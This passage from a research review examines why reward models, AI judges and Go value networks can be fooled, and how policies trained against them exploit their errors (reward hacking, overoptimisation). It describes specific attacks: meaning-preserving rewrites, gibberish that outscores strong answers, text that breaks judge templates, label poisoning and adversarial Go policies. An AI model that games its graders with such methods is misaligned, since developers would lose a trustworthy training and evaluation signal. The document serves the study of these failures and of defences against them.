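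The same essay concedes that choosing by a proxy works well when the proxy and the true value follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, as in selection above. It adds that nobody had yet convincingly set out exactly when the curse applies. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* addresses this question and cites a 2022 result that, under certain conditions, omitting terms from a reward function can let the proxy rise while true reward falls. To predict failure, we therefore need to know how a score's errors are distributed and which responses the optimiser can reach, as well as that the score is imperfect.

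### What counts as a small change to a text

Image researchers can use a limit such as 8/255 because a change of that size almost never turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Text has no natural equivalent, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

One solution keeps the definition of robust usefulness but replaces the ε-limit with the set of rewrites that careful readers judge equally good. A cue is then non-robust if such a rewrite can remove or reverse it. Length may qualify, because a writer can pad a response without improving it. But readers can easily see length, so non-robust cues in text can be perceptible. The new definition also relies on human judgements of quality, which the reward model was supposed to learn.

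*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) defines failure by the outcome instead. It groups reward models with retrievers and rerankers, which score documents for search systems, because all of them fail when they give a high score to a rejected response or other unwanted text. This definition allows attacks to be compared without measuring distance, but someone still has to know which text is unwanted.

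Text is also discrete. In the image experiments, an attacker can change thousands of pixels by an unnoticeable amount each, but changing text means replacing whole tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 200-token response has about 25.6 million possible single replacements. An attack called HotFlip uses gradients to pick out promising ones. Something similar to the image attack may still be possible in a long response, where hundreds of choices between near-synonyms could each raise the score slightly.

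### How a policy finds high scores

PGD alters one given photograph, whereas a policy has no fixed starting point. The policy uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so training most strongly reinforces exploits that work on many prompts.

In standard RLHF, the optimiser also can reinforce only responses that the policy has sampled, rather than following the reward model's gradient with respect to the text. If a run with InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts sampled 100 responses to each, its chance of producing the one-in-10¹² response described above would be about three in a million. Reinforcement learning may therefore never find the bad policy that the heavy-tail theorem shows to exist.

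Habits of style are much easier to find because they vary from one response to the next, so every batch provides evidence that a little more x₂ raises the score. Reinforcement learning should therefore exploit common predictive cues more readily than isolated quirks. PGD does not favor common cues, and most of its successes at the smallest limit that Crawford and colleagues tested were adversarial bugs.

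A policy can attack a reward model without a fixed input. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to generate adversarial examples. These examples reliably exposed weaknesses in large reward models, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Because this policy was trained specifically to find errors, its success shows that reinforcement learning can find them, but not how often ordinary training does.

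According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, a main system is more likely to exploit a learned helper that supplies its training signal, as a reward model does. Exploitation is less likely if the main system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output, as when developers use the helper only to inspect the system. More computing power also makes exploits easier to develop, though in some designs developers can limit how hard the system optimises.

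### When the raters are wrong

Some cues influence people as well as reward models. If raters prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, a reward model that favours confidence predicts their preferences accurately. The fault is in the labels, so making the reward model robust to adversarial rewrites would not remove it. Image classifiers rarely have this problem because people usually agree about what a photograph shows.

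New raters could help distinguish the two faults. If they dislike a high-scoring response, the reward model has predicted their preferences incorrectly. If they like it but an expert finds it wrong, the labels were probably misleading too.

Simplicia, the AI optimist in Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, argues that biased ratings might cause only a small loss of performance. She points out that networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong label. A reply in the discussion quotes Yudkowsky's point that human errors are systematic. More data cancels random errors but teaches a model to reproduce systematic ones.

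Sanyal and colleagues found that networks trained with random label errors could remain accurate on ordinary images while becoming much easier to attack. The digit result concerns average accuracy, and the argument about reward models is that average accuracy is not enough.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, cited in the same discussion, distinguishes between two systems for labelling videos: one predicts which label a person would give, and the other models what the video shows. If a video shows a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it "apple", the first system might answer "apple" because a person might take the money, and that would be a correct prediction of human behaviour. So a reward model could, in principle, have no adversarial examples and still be a poor target to optimise.

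### Whether strong search finds the errors

Some alignment researchers expect a strong enough optimiser to find a learned grader's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally that developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, and that training does not reliably produce a model that pursues what they wrote. The resulting gap between what developers want and what the model pursues may be harmless in many situations but can cause serious failures under strong optimisation.

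The forum discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* applies the idea to an agent that plans. The agent uses one network to predict the effects of actions, another to propose actions and a value network to rate the results. A tree search then picks the action with the best rating. If some bad outcomes receive very high ratings, the search will tend to find them, even though it wasn't designed to attack the value network. The contributor who gives this example exempts language models without a planning component. But reinforcement learning can exploit a learned score during training even if the finished model does no explicit search.

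Another contributor objects that an agent can search in many directions and need not search for errors. Suppose an agent has learned to make diamonds, and its value network would also accept a cheap fake, called a "Liemond". Training has reinforced the kinds of thinking that led to real diamonds, such as studying geology, but not a search for flaws in the agent's own idea of a diamond. The first contributor replies that a new environment can offer kinds of fake that never arose in training, and making one might look like an ordinary good idea to the agent.

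The two-coordinate example supports part of each position. The gradient edit exploits the flaw immediately, because the score rises fastest along the style coordinate. The KL-penalised policy optimises the same score but also improves quality, as long as its starting distribution matches the data.

### Avoiding the search for high scores

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) that developers should avoid pitting search against a grader in this way. They compare two children whose mother hopes they will work hard at school. One child cares only about doing what she would rate as hard work. As that child becomes cleverer, flattering or misleading her becomes a better way to get high ratings. The other cares about working hard and has no reason to look for mistakes in her judgement.

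Turner and Baker call the first design grader optimisation, meaning that the agent's main or only goal is a high evaluation. An agent can evaluate its options without being a grader optimiser, as a person does when they think of five ways to spend an afternoon and pick the most appealing. Turner and Baker think that no one will find a grader that gives sensible marks to every plan a very capable agent could devise, and that safety should therefore not depend on having one.

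In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner adds that a training objective need not become the agent's goal. Rewards change the computations that produce an agent's behaviour, as a chisel shapes a statue that doesn't resemble it. So an imperfect training signal might still produce an agent that cares about the right thing.

This criticism does not rule out reward models, and Turner says in the comments that using an evaluative model to guide training "seems non-doomed to me". But if responses with more x₂ receive higher scores, training makes them more common, so a policy can exploit a reward model even if high scores are not its goal. Turner's distinction therefore gives little reason to expect less overoptimisation during training. It matters more for an agent that uses a value network to choose plans after training.

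In the same comments, the researcher Wei Dai objects that a limited search can also find dangerous errors, since people consider only a few plans at a time yet still fall for scams and invent harmful ideologies. Dai adds that a developer who avoids maximisation might lose to a competitor who does not. Turner replies that people seldom look for ways to deceive themselves, whereas a grader optimiser has an incentive to find the grader's errors. Searching every possible plan also wastes effort, because the agent must then defend its evaluations against the misleading plans it generates.

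Another exchange concerns whether sampling from a model differs from searching for the best output. One commenter notes that conditioning a model on a desired result is much like maximising a score with a KL penalty, so sampling and searching might seem equivalent. Another imagines using a language model to write a 600-token essay praising a company. Sampling should give a reasonable essay, but searching for the highest-scoring text might give "good" repeated 600 times.

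The two methods differ even if the search also favours text that is probable under the model. Suppose that 10³⁰ sensible essays share almost all the probability, about 10⁻³⁰ each, while one repetitive text has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A search for the most probable text picks the repetitive one, but sampling produces it only once in ten billion tries. A KL penalty applies to the whole distribution and, all else equal, is smaller when the responses are more varied. A search for a single text doesn't take this variety into account.

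That protection depends on the size of β. In the formula for the best policy, if one response scores 10β higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Wei Dai similarly points out that choosing at random, with better options given higher probability, differs little from always choosing the best option when the gap in value is large.

### What adversarial examples say about learned values

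A third group doubts that adversarial examples reveal much about whether a model has learned what people value. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Doomimir expects any learned function to have "weird squiggles" that become dangerous when a powerful system optimises over them. Simplicia replies that adversarial examples often correspond to predictive features. On that view, they result from what the training data and objective favour, which developers can change, rather than from an unavoidable defect of neural networks. Simplicia also notes that networks have learned complex tasks such as writing fluent English, even though almost all possible programs fail at them.

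The image experiments only partly support Simplicia's argument, because networks have adversarial bugs as well as useful non-robust features. A useful feature can also be bad to maximise, as x₂ is in the example.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope questions whether intuitions from computer security are a good guide to alignment. Security engineers assume that an intelligent opponent is looking for any flaw, but a training process need not behave like such an opponent. Pope accepts that shaping an AI's behaviour may be difficult, partly because developers often do not know the exact form of a learned reward function.

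Doomimir's main reply is that the hard part is what happens when a system searches for new behaviour, not learning complex behaviour from the training data. A reward model therefore needs more than accuracy on natural responses. The one in the two-coordinate example has learned something real about quality and ranks natural responses almost perfectly. But most of the variation in its score comes from style, and its accuracy on fresh pairs doesn't show how easily an optimiser could change style alone.

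## What has been found in reward models, AI judges and value networks

A cue in a response is useful but non-robust if it predicts people's preferences on ordinary data and a writer can add or remove it without changing the response's quality. Existing comparisons can show whether a cue predicts preferences, but to find out whether it can change while quality stays the same, researchers have to rewrite responses and ask people about the results. Many studies of reward models report only that a rewrite changed the score, which would happen with either a predictive cue or a quirk of one network.

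### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied response length, the most familiar cue. They trained a reward model on each of three sets of comparisons: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), answers from technical forums ranked by upvotes (Stack), and dialogues with machine-made preferences (RLCD). They then used each reward model to train a Llama language model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Other language models, used in place of human judges, compared the trained model's responses with those of the starting model.

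| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100; 230 | 203; 257 | 59; 94 |
| Share of the score increase not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
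| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Length meets the first condition, usefulness, but only weakly. A feature that equals +1 when the first response is longer and −1 when it is shorter has a usefulness of 0.11 on WebGPT, 0.19 on Stack and 0.26 on RLCD. The reward models' scores follow length much more closely than that. This doesn't prove that the models overweight length, because human choices are noisy and scores are not. A model that has learned little besides one weak cue will produce scores that correlate almost perfectly with it.

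The reward model trained on WebGPT seems to have learned little besides response length. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer responses won no more often than shorter ones, then trained a new reward model on the rest. The new model's scores had a correlation of −0.13 with length, and its accuracy was 52.6%, hardly better than guessing, although the smaller dataset may also have lowered its accuracy.

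The same intervention on Stack lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained on it won 57% of comparisons against the policy trained on the more accurate reward model. Its responses averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's. We would expect the less accurate reward model to produce a better policy if part of the original's accuracy came from a cue that is easy to exploit. On RLCD, however, balancing hardly reduced the correlation with length, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons.

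The second half of the test is harder to judge from these experiments. Rewarding responses only for being close to a target length produced nearly the same win rates as the learned reward. Even if the language models that judged the responses prefer long ones, that can't fully explain this result. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, the win rates were only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these responses were longer than those of the policy trained for length. They suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to write more descriptively instead, which would mean that the extra length came with some extra content.

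### Changing one cue at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied both halves of the test to five cues: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement with the user. They had a language model rewrite a response to strengthen one cue. Because rewriting can change other features too, they had the result rewritten again without the cue and compared the two rewrites. For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. They tested four reward models and three AI judges (language models used to compare or grade responses) on the same pairs. To see what the reward models could have learned, they also examined 2,500 of the human comparisons on which all four had trained.

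Lists pass the first half of the test, since people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two responses in the training data used one. They fail the second half because people, like the reward models, strongly preferred lists in the rewritten pairs, and model and human preferences differed on only about 15% of pairs. Adding a list therefore makes a response seem better to its readers. If it doesn't also make the response more informative, the error comes from the raters.

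Jargon is the closest match to a useful non-robust feature. In the training data, people chose the response with more jargon 54.4% of the time, so jargon slightly predicted their choices. The reward models apparently learned a strong preference for jargon from this weak correlation. When a rewrite added jargon and little else, they disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs.

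They did equally badly on vagueness. It is less clear how vagueness fits the scheme, because Bharadwaj and colleagues identify lists and jargon, but not vagueness, as cues that people had favoured in training. A preference for vague answers might come from something that usually accompanies vagueness, such as covering many points.

Reward models and AI judges responded differently to flattery. The reward models chose the flattering response about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. The AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Someone could therefore usually sway an AI judge by making a response agree with the user, even though this doesn't make it more appealing to the average reader.

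Averaged over all five cues, the correlation with preference was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the cues as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this understates the difference because the correlations have opposite signs. Some of the gap may come from the method, since a rewrite that exaggerates one cue makes it conspicuous. People may object to jargon in such a pair that they would not notice in an ordinary one.

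### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the wording of responses without targeting any one cue. Their *reWordBench* applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two responses. Some transformations were paraphrases, typing errors or extra spaces around punctuation. Others were more adversarial, such as adding code comments that praised the wrong code and criticised the right code. Each was meant to leave the correct ranking unchanged. All ten leading reward models tested became less accurate, in many cases falling below 50%. Of the seven that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original test lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

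If a transformation pushes a reward model's accuracy below 50%, something in the new text must point towards the wrong response, because a transformation that only destroyed information would leave the model guessing. But natural paraphrases did much less damage than the transformations did on average. For a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, paraphrasing lowered accuracy on ordinary conversations by 5.0 percentage points, compared with an average of 15.3 points across all the transformations. On reasoning problems, the falls were 4.9 and 20.7 points.

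One transformation comes close to testing whether a reward model relies on a feature that is both useful and non-robust. In every mathematics problem in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one puts it under a heading. The format therefore predicts the label perfectly in this benchmark, and swapping the two formats leaves the mathematics unchanged. After the swap, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. If the model had relied on format alone, its accuracy would have fallen below 5%, so the mathematics must have decided most pairs and the format a substantial minority. However, the experiment doesn't establish that boxed answers predict preference in the comparisons the model was trained on.

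Wu and colleagues designed their transformations without reference to any particular model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a targeted attack that is closer to PGD. The attack uses the reward model's gradient to find the words that most affect the score, has a language model replace them without changing the meaning, and repeats the process until the worse response scores higher. In one example, paraphrasing two replies to a user who enjoys getting drunk made the reward model score the reply that went along with the drinking above the sensible one.

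The paper attributes such reversals to useful non-robust features, citing Ilyas and colleagues, but its main experiments test only the fragile half of that description. To find the features responsible, it compares the two responses in each pair. For each direction in the network's activations it takes the absolute difference

$$d_j=\left|f_j(\text{preferred response})-f_j(\text{rejected response})\right|$$

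and calls the direction unstable if the attack changes the average of d_j by a large amount. It treats a large d_j as a sign that the direction carries information about preference. But an absolute difference does not record which response had the higher value. A direction that is strongly active in one response of each pair, chosen at random, would have a large d_j and a usefulness of zero.

The experiments show that the attack leaves a detectable trace inside the network. For one leading reward model, a small classifier could tell pairs with reversed preferences from unaltered pairs 94.6% of the time using directions from a sparse autoencoder, but only 50.9% of the time using the raw activations. The trace could come from predictive cues or from quirks. To tell which, the researchers would need to check whether the unstable directions predict human choices on unaltered pairs, which would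 be easy with the data they already have.

### Measured curves of overoptimisation

A rewritten pair tests a reward model's score at one point, but the concern is what happens when a policy is optimised to raise that score as high as it can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first careful measurement of this. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every step, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which were used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

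They optimised in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy, and have different values for the two methods. In both cases the gold score rises, reaches a peak and falls, while the proxy score continues to rise. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning is flatter, and would return to its starting level only at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, and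 it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The policy's size had little effect on where the peak occurred. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score that the policy reached at a given divergence, so it acted like early stopping.

Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed, the expected gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, only more slowly, as quality did in the earlier worked example. A real fall after the peak therefore means that the noise has a different distribution, or that high proxy scores come at the expense of something the gold model rewards. The curve doesn't identify what that is. It also compares the proxy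 with another network, not with people, so if both models overvalue length, a policy that pads its responses will look as if it is improving.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fits those curves too. Correcting the objective for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length is not the only cue the models exploit. Smaller models exploited length more strongly than larger ones.

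Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always reduce true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks all responses correctly, so its error can do no harm. It also cites a 2025 analysis in which true reward can improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours.

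Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how high the peak can be for a given amount of human data. In their model every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy learns about these rewards only from M comparisons and may move a KL divergence of at most K from its start. Its average gain in true reward is then at most

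$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to the current prompt. The two terms correspond to two limits. A policy that stays close to its start cannot concentrate on the best responses, and a policy with few comparisons doesn't know which ones are best. The second limit rises very slowly. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ, so a thousandfold increase in data raises the ceiling by about 38%.

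They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, which fitted far better than M or the square root of M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well.

This theory gives a different reason for caution than non-robust features do. The model treats rewards as independent, so responses share no cues and comparing some responses gives no information about the others. The limit therefore comes only from missing information. In the construction that Aouad and colleagues use to show that the limit is nearly attainable, the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data, so on average the true reward never falls below the proxy's prediction. Missing information can explain why the gains level off, but the true reward declines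 only if the proxy is systematically wrong.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examined three tasks in which learned rewards seemed very close to the true reward but led to severe failures when a policy optimised them. Some of the failures disappeared when the researchers removed input features that had no causal effect on the true reward, which is direct evidence that the reward models had been using those features.

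*Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a language model through reinforcement learning on legal questions. The proxy reward rose while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A measure of how lawyerly the answers looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum. An authoritative manner is easy to produce without being right, so it is a non-robust feature. The results do not establish that it was also a useful one, which would require that citations and legal language were associated with correct answers before training began.

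### Gibberish with very high scores

All these cues are ones a reader could notice. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for inputs that get high scores although they mean nothing at all. Their attack trains a language model by reinforcement learning, with one unusual step:

1. The attacking model writes an ordinary response to a prompt, which a computer stores as a sequence of token numbers.
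2. A fixed rule replaces each token with another, so that the response turns into nonsense. One version of the rule reads the numbers with a different model's vocabulary, and another shuffles the vocabulary at random.
3. The target reward model scores the nonsense as an answer to the prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with no KL penalty.

The attacker needs only the reward model's scores, not its parameters or gradients. Zhang and colleagues attacked two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The one built on Llama had ranked first on RewardBench 2. They tested 100 prompts with eight responses each, and counted a response as successful if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

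| Input | Llama reward model: average score | Success | Qwen reward model: average score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, other model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

If the 26.3-point lead is read as the log-odds of a human choice, it implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish to GPT-5's answer.

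Zhang and colleagues call these inputs adversarial examples, but they are not slightly changed versions of other inputs, and a person would never mistake them for good answers. They belong to the large space of text that the training comparisons never covered. Random tokens score low, so the reward models do not overrate all unfamiliar text. They overrate particular inputs, which took a search to find.

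It is unclear whether these patterns exploit a feature of preference data or are adversarial bugs. Gibberish hardly ever appears in human comparisons, so as a whole pattern it cannot predict preference on ordinary data, which suggests a bug. But the perturbations that PGD adds to photographs also look like noise, and they contain information about the classes. Something in the gibberish might activate the same internal directions as a thorough, well-organised answer, in which case the attack would be exploiting a useful cue through unnatural input.

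When Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses from one version of the attack, the average score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers at every length up to 1,792 tokens, where it was about +7. At the full 2,048 tokens, it was above +30. A cue that added a little to the score each time it occurred would have raised the score steadily. The sudden jump looks more like a narrow quirk, but this is weak evidence, because the attacker only received scores for complete responses and had no reason to make shorter ones score well.

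Transfer between reward models would be better evidence. Because the attack produces text, anyone could test the gibberish made for the Llama reward model on the Qwen one, but Zhang and colleagues do not report doing so. They cite earlier findings that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, which suggests the gibberish would transfer poorly. Even good transfer would not settle the question, because two networks can share the same interference, as Stevinson and colleagues showed with toy networks. Settling it would require showing that a reward model trained on the gibberish learns something true about ordinary responses.

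An earlier attack, Adv-RM, introduced in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, cannot be used to answer the question. Its attacking policy looks for responses that one reward model scores highly and on which a second reward model disagrees. Like Nakkiran's attack on image classifiers, this method will tend to find quirks of a single model, whether those quirks are common or rare among the errors that ordinary training would exploit.

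The gibberish attack also provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF would produce such text. The attack succeeds largely because its replacement rule starts the search among nonsense, and even there only 9 of the 800 shuffled responses beat GPT-5's answers before training began. A normal policy starts from fluent writing, so it would almost never produce the first successful gibberish example for reinforcement learning to build on.

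### Attacks on AI judges

An AI judge has an extra weakness because it reads the response in the same prompt as its own instructions. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe several kinds of attack. Some add a very short piece of text, in one case a single punctuation mark, that raises the grade whatever the answer says. Others present the answer as something most people agree with, or imitate the layout of careful reasoning. Changing the order in which a judge sees two responses can also change its verdict. In another attack, a program that gave no real answer to any question achieved high win rates by submitting text that disrupted the judge's template.

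These attacks probably work for different reasons. The layout of careful reasoning likely correlates with good answers in ordinary data and is easy to copy, so it could well be a useful non-robust feature. Text that breaks a template exploits how the developer assembled the prompt, a security flaw that would exist even if the judge assessed quality perfectly. The order of two responses is not part of either response, and in a balanced dataset it doesn't predict which one is better.

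Some attacks of this kind transfer between models. *JevAdvBench* (2026) tested decision models, which, like AI judges, choose between given options. It searched for altered questions that misled one such model, Jev, then gave the same questions to eight others without further search. Each of the eight changed between 34.0% and 51.7% of its correct decisions. Open-Jev-9B, the most consistent of the eight under harmless rewording, still changed 45.5% of its correct decisions.

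Changes to wording or structure misled each of the eight models less than 13% of the time. Attacks that added misleading context worked much better, and supplying flawed reasoning was the most effective method on five of the models. This transfer differs from transfer between image classifiers, where the shared weakness is invisible to people, because people can read a bad argument and some might be persuaded by it too. The models share a tendency to accept arguments, which is useful on ordinary questions, where most arguments are presumably sound.

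### Go programs

Go is unusually well suited to finding errors in a value network because its rules determine who has won, whereas judging whether a language model's response is good takes a person. KataGo, a leading Go program that plays far better than any person, uses one neural network both to estimate the value of a position and to propose moves. It combines this network with a search through possible continuations.

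Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. These adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by leading it into serious blunders rather than by playing well. The method also worked against other leading Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and use it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

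KataGo's case closely parallels what some alignment researchers fear about learned graders. The program is indisputably strong on ordinary positions, but a directed search still found a weakness. However, an opponent ran that search, and KataGo's own search for high-value moves had not ruined its play against normal opponents. The result also concerns the whole program, so it doesn't show how much of the weakness lies in the value network rather than in the network that proposes moves.

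The attack also works against other programs, and humans can carry it out, so a quirk of one network's parameters is unlikely to explain it. The programs may all have learned a rule that is reliable in the positions strong players reach but wrong in the ones the adversary creates. Such a rule would be useful but easy to exploit, although the adversary has to play many legal moves to create such a position rather than slightly altering an existing one. Alternatively, the programs may all have seen too few positions of this kind to learn any rule for them. Measuring how well the mistaken judgement predicts the winner in ordinary games could distinguish these explanations.

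KataGo's developers and outside researchers have tried to remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against their attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three remedies: training on positions built by hand, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some protected the program against known attacks, but by 2024 none had withstood an adversary newly trained against it. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the original cyclic attack, which centres on a ring-shaped group of stones. The failure of a new architecture is further evidence that the weakness comes from what such programs learn from their games, not from one design.

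### The missing experiment

For image classifiers, the best evidence that adversarial perturbations contain predictive features came from the shifted-target set, with its consistently wrong labels. An equivalent experiment for reward models would have four steps:

1. Take pairs of responses that people have compared, and a reward model that ranks them correctly.
2. Edit both responses in each pair until the reward model reverses its ranking, and have readers confirm that the edits left the better response better.
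3. Label the worse response as the preferred one.
4. Train a new reward model on these pairs and test it on unaltered pairs with their true labels.

A new reward model that learned from the visible quality of the responses would have an accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, because every label in its training data is wrong. Its accuracy could exceed 50% only if the edits contained cues that predict human preferences.

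In the two-measurement example, the new reward model's accuracy could vary widely depending on what the original reward model relied on. If the edits shift quality and style by 0.2 each, and style is the predictive measurement x₂, the new model learns −0.8x₁ + 40x₂ and ranks 98.2% of ordinary pairs correctly. If the original model relied on the meaningless x₃ instead, the new one learns −0.8x₁ + 80x₃ and ranks only 39.1% correctly.

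A limited literature search found no experiment of this kind. The strict claim, that the errors an optimiser exploits in reward models rest on features that predict preference, is therefore untested. The evidence on length and jargon supports the weaker claim that some cues a reward model uses both predict preference and are easy to change.

Several studies have used reward models' failures as training data, but not to test whether the patterns behind those failures are informative. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* adds about 1,000 adversarial responses to the training data but labels them as rejected. The new reward model therefore learns to rely less on the patterns in them, so its accuracy cannot show whether those patterns were informative. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) also searches for a reward model's failures and adds them to the training data, to make the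 model more robust.

Researchers who study data poisoning train models on wrong labels, but they do it to measure how much damage the labels cause. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that manipulated a reward model by reversing as few as 0.3% of the preference labels. The missing experiment would test whether a reward model trained entirely on false labels can still learn what people prefer.

With text, unlike photographs, an unrestricted search for edits might lengthen the worse response and add a list, and a new reward model could learn from those changes without any hidden cue. Researchers could run the experiment twice, once with unrestricted edits and once with length, format and tone held fixed. High accuracy in the second version would be the first good evidence that reward models use predictive patterns that readers do not notice.

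## What defences reveal about the cause

When a defence stops an attack, we learn something about what the attack was exploiting. Explanations of adversarial examples differ in which defences they predict will work and which will fail, for reward models as well as for classifiers.

If the errors are quirks of one trained model, averaging several separately trained models should reduce them, and so should smoother training. Removing the quirks should not reduce accuracy, because they don't help the model predict. Engstrom and colleagues note that this would be good news, since building better models might then be enough to achieve robustness.

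If the errors come from cues that really predict the label, models trained on the same data will tend to make the same errors, and averaging their predictions will not remove them. Only training the models not to rely on those cues should help, and it should lower accuracy on ordinary data, because the cues are useful there.

If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, a network whose concepts overlap less should be harder to fool even when trained on the same data, and it would not necessarily be less accurate on ordinary inputs.

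We can't tell which of these explanations is right from the success of adversarial training, because it penalises whatever an attack can use and, in toy networks, also tends to reduce superposition. Its side effects are more informative, as are narrower defences such as sharpness-aware training, which removed many bugs but left shared features as fragile as before.

Researchers also have to test a defence against new attacks, because reusing inputs that fooled the undefended model can make the defence look much stronger than it is. In the earlier worked example, suppose a defence averages the scores of five classifiers. Each computes x₁ + 40x₂ + 40z, where z is a meaningless measurement that only that classifier uses. Moving one z by 0.2 raises that classifier's score by 8 but the average by only 1.6. An attacker who knows about the average can move all five z measurements by 0.2 and raise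 the average by 8.

### What robustness costs a classifier

Researchers who report robust accuracy with AutoAttack run a new attack on each classifier, but the attack can make only small changes to the images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and compares their accuracy on normal images with that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages.

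| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference from ordinary models on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

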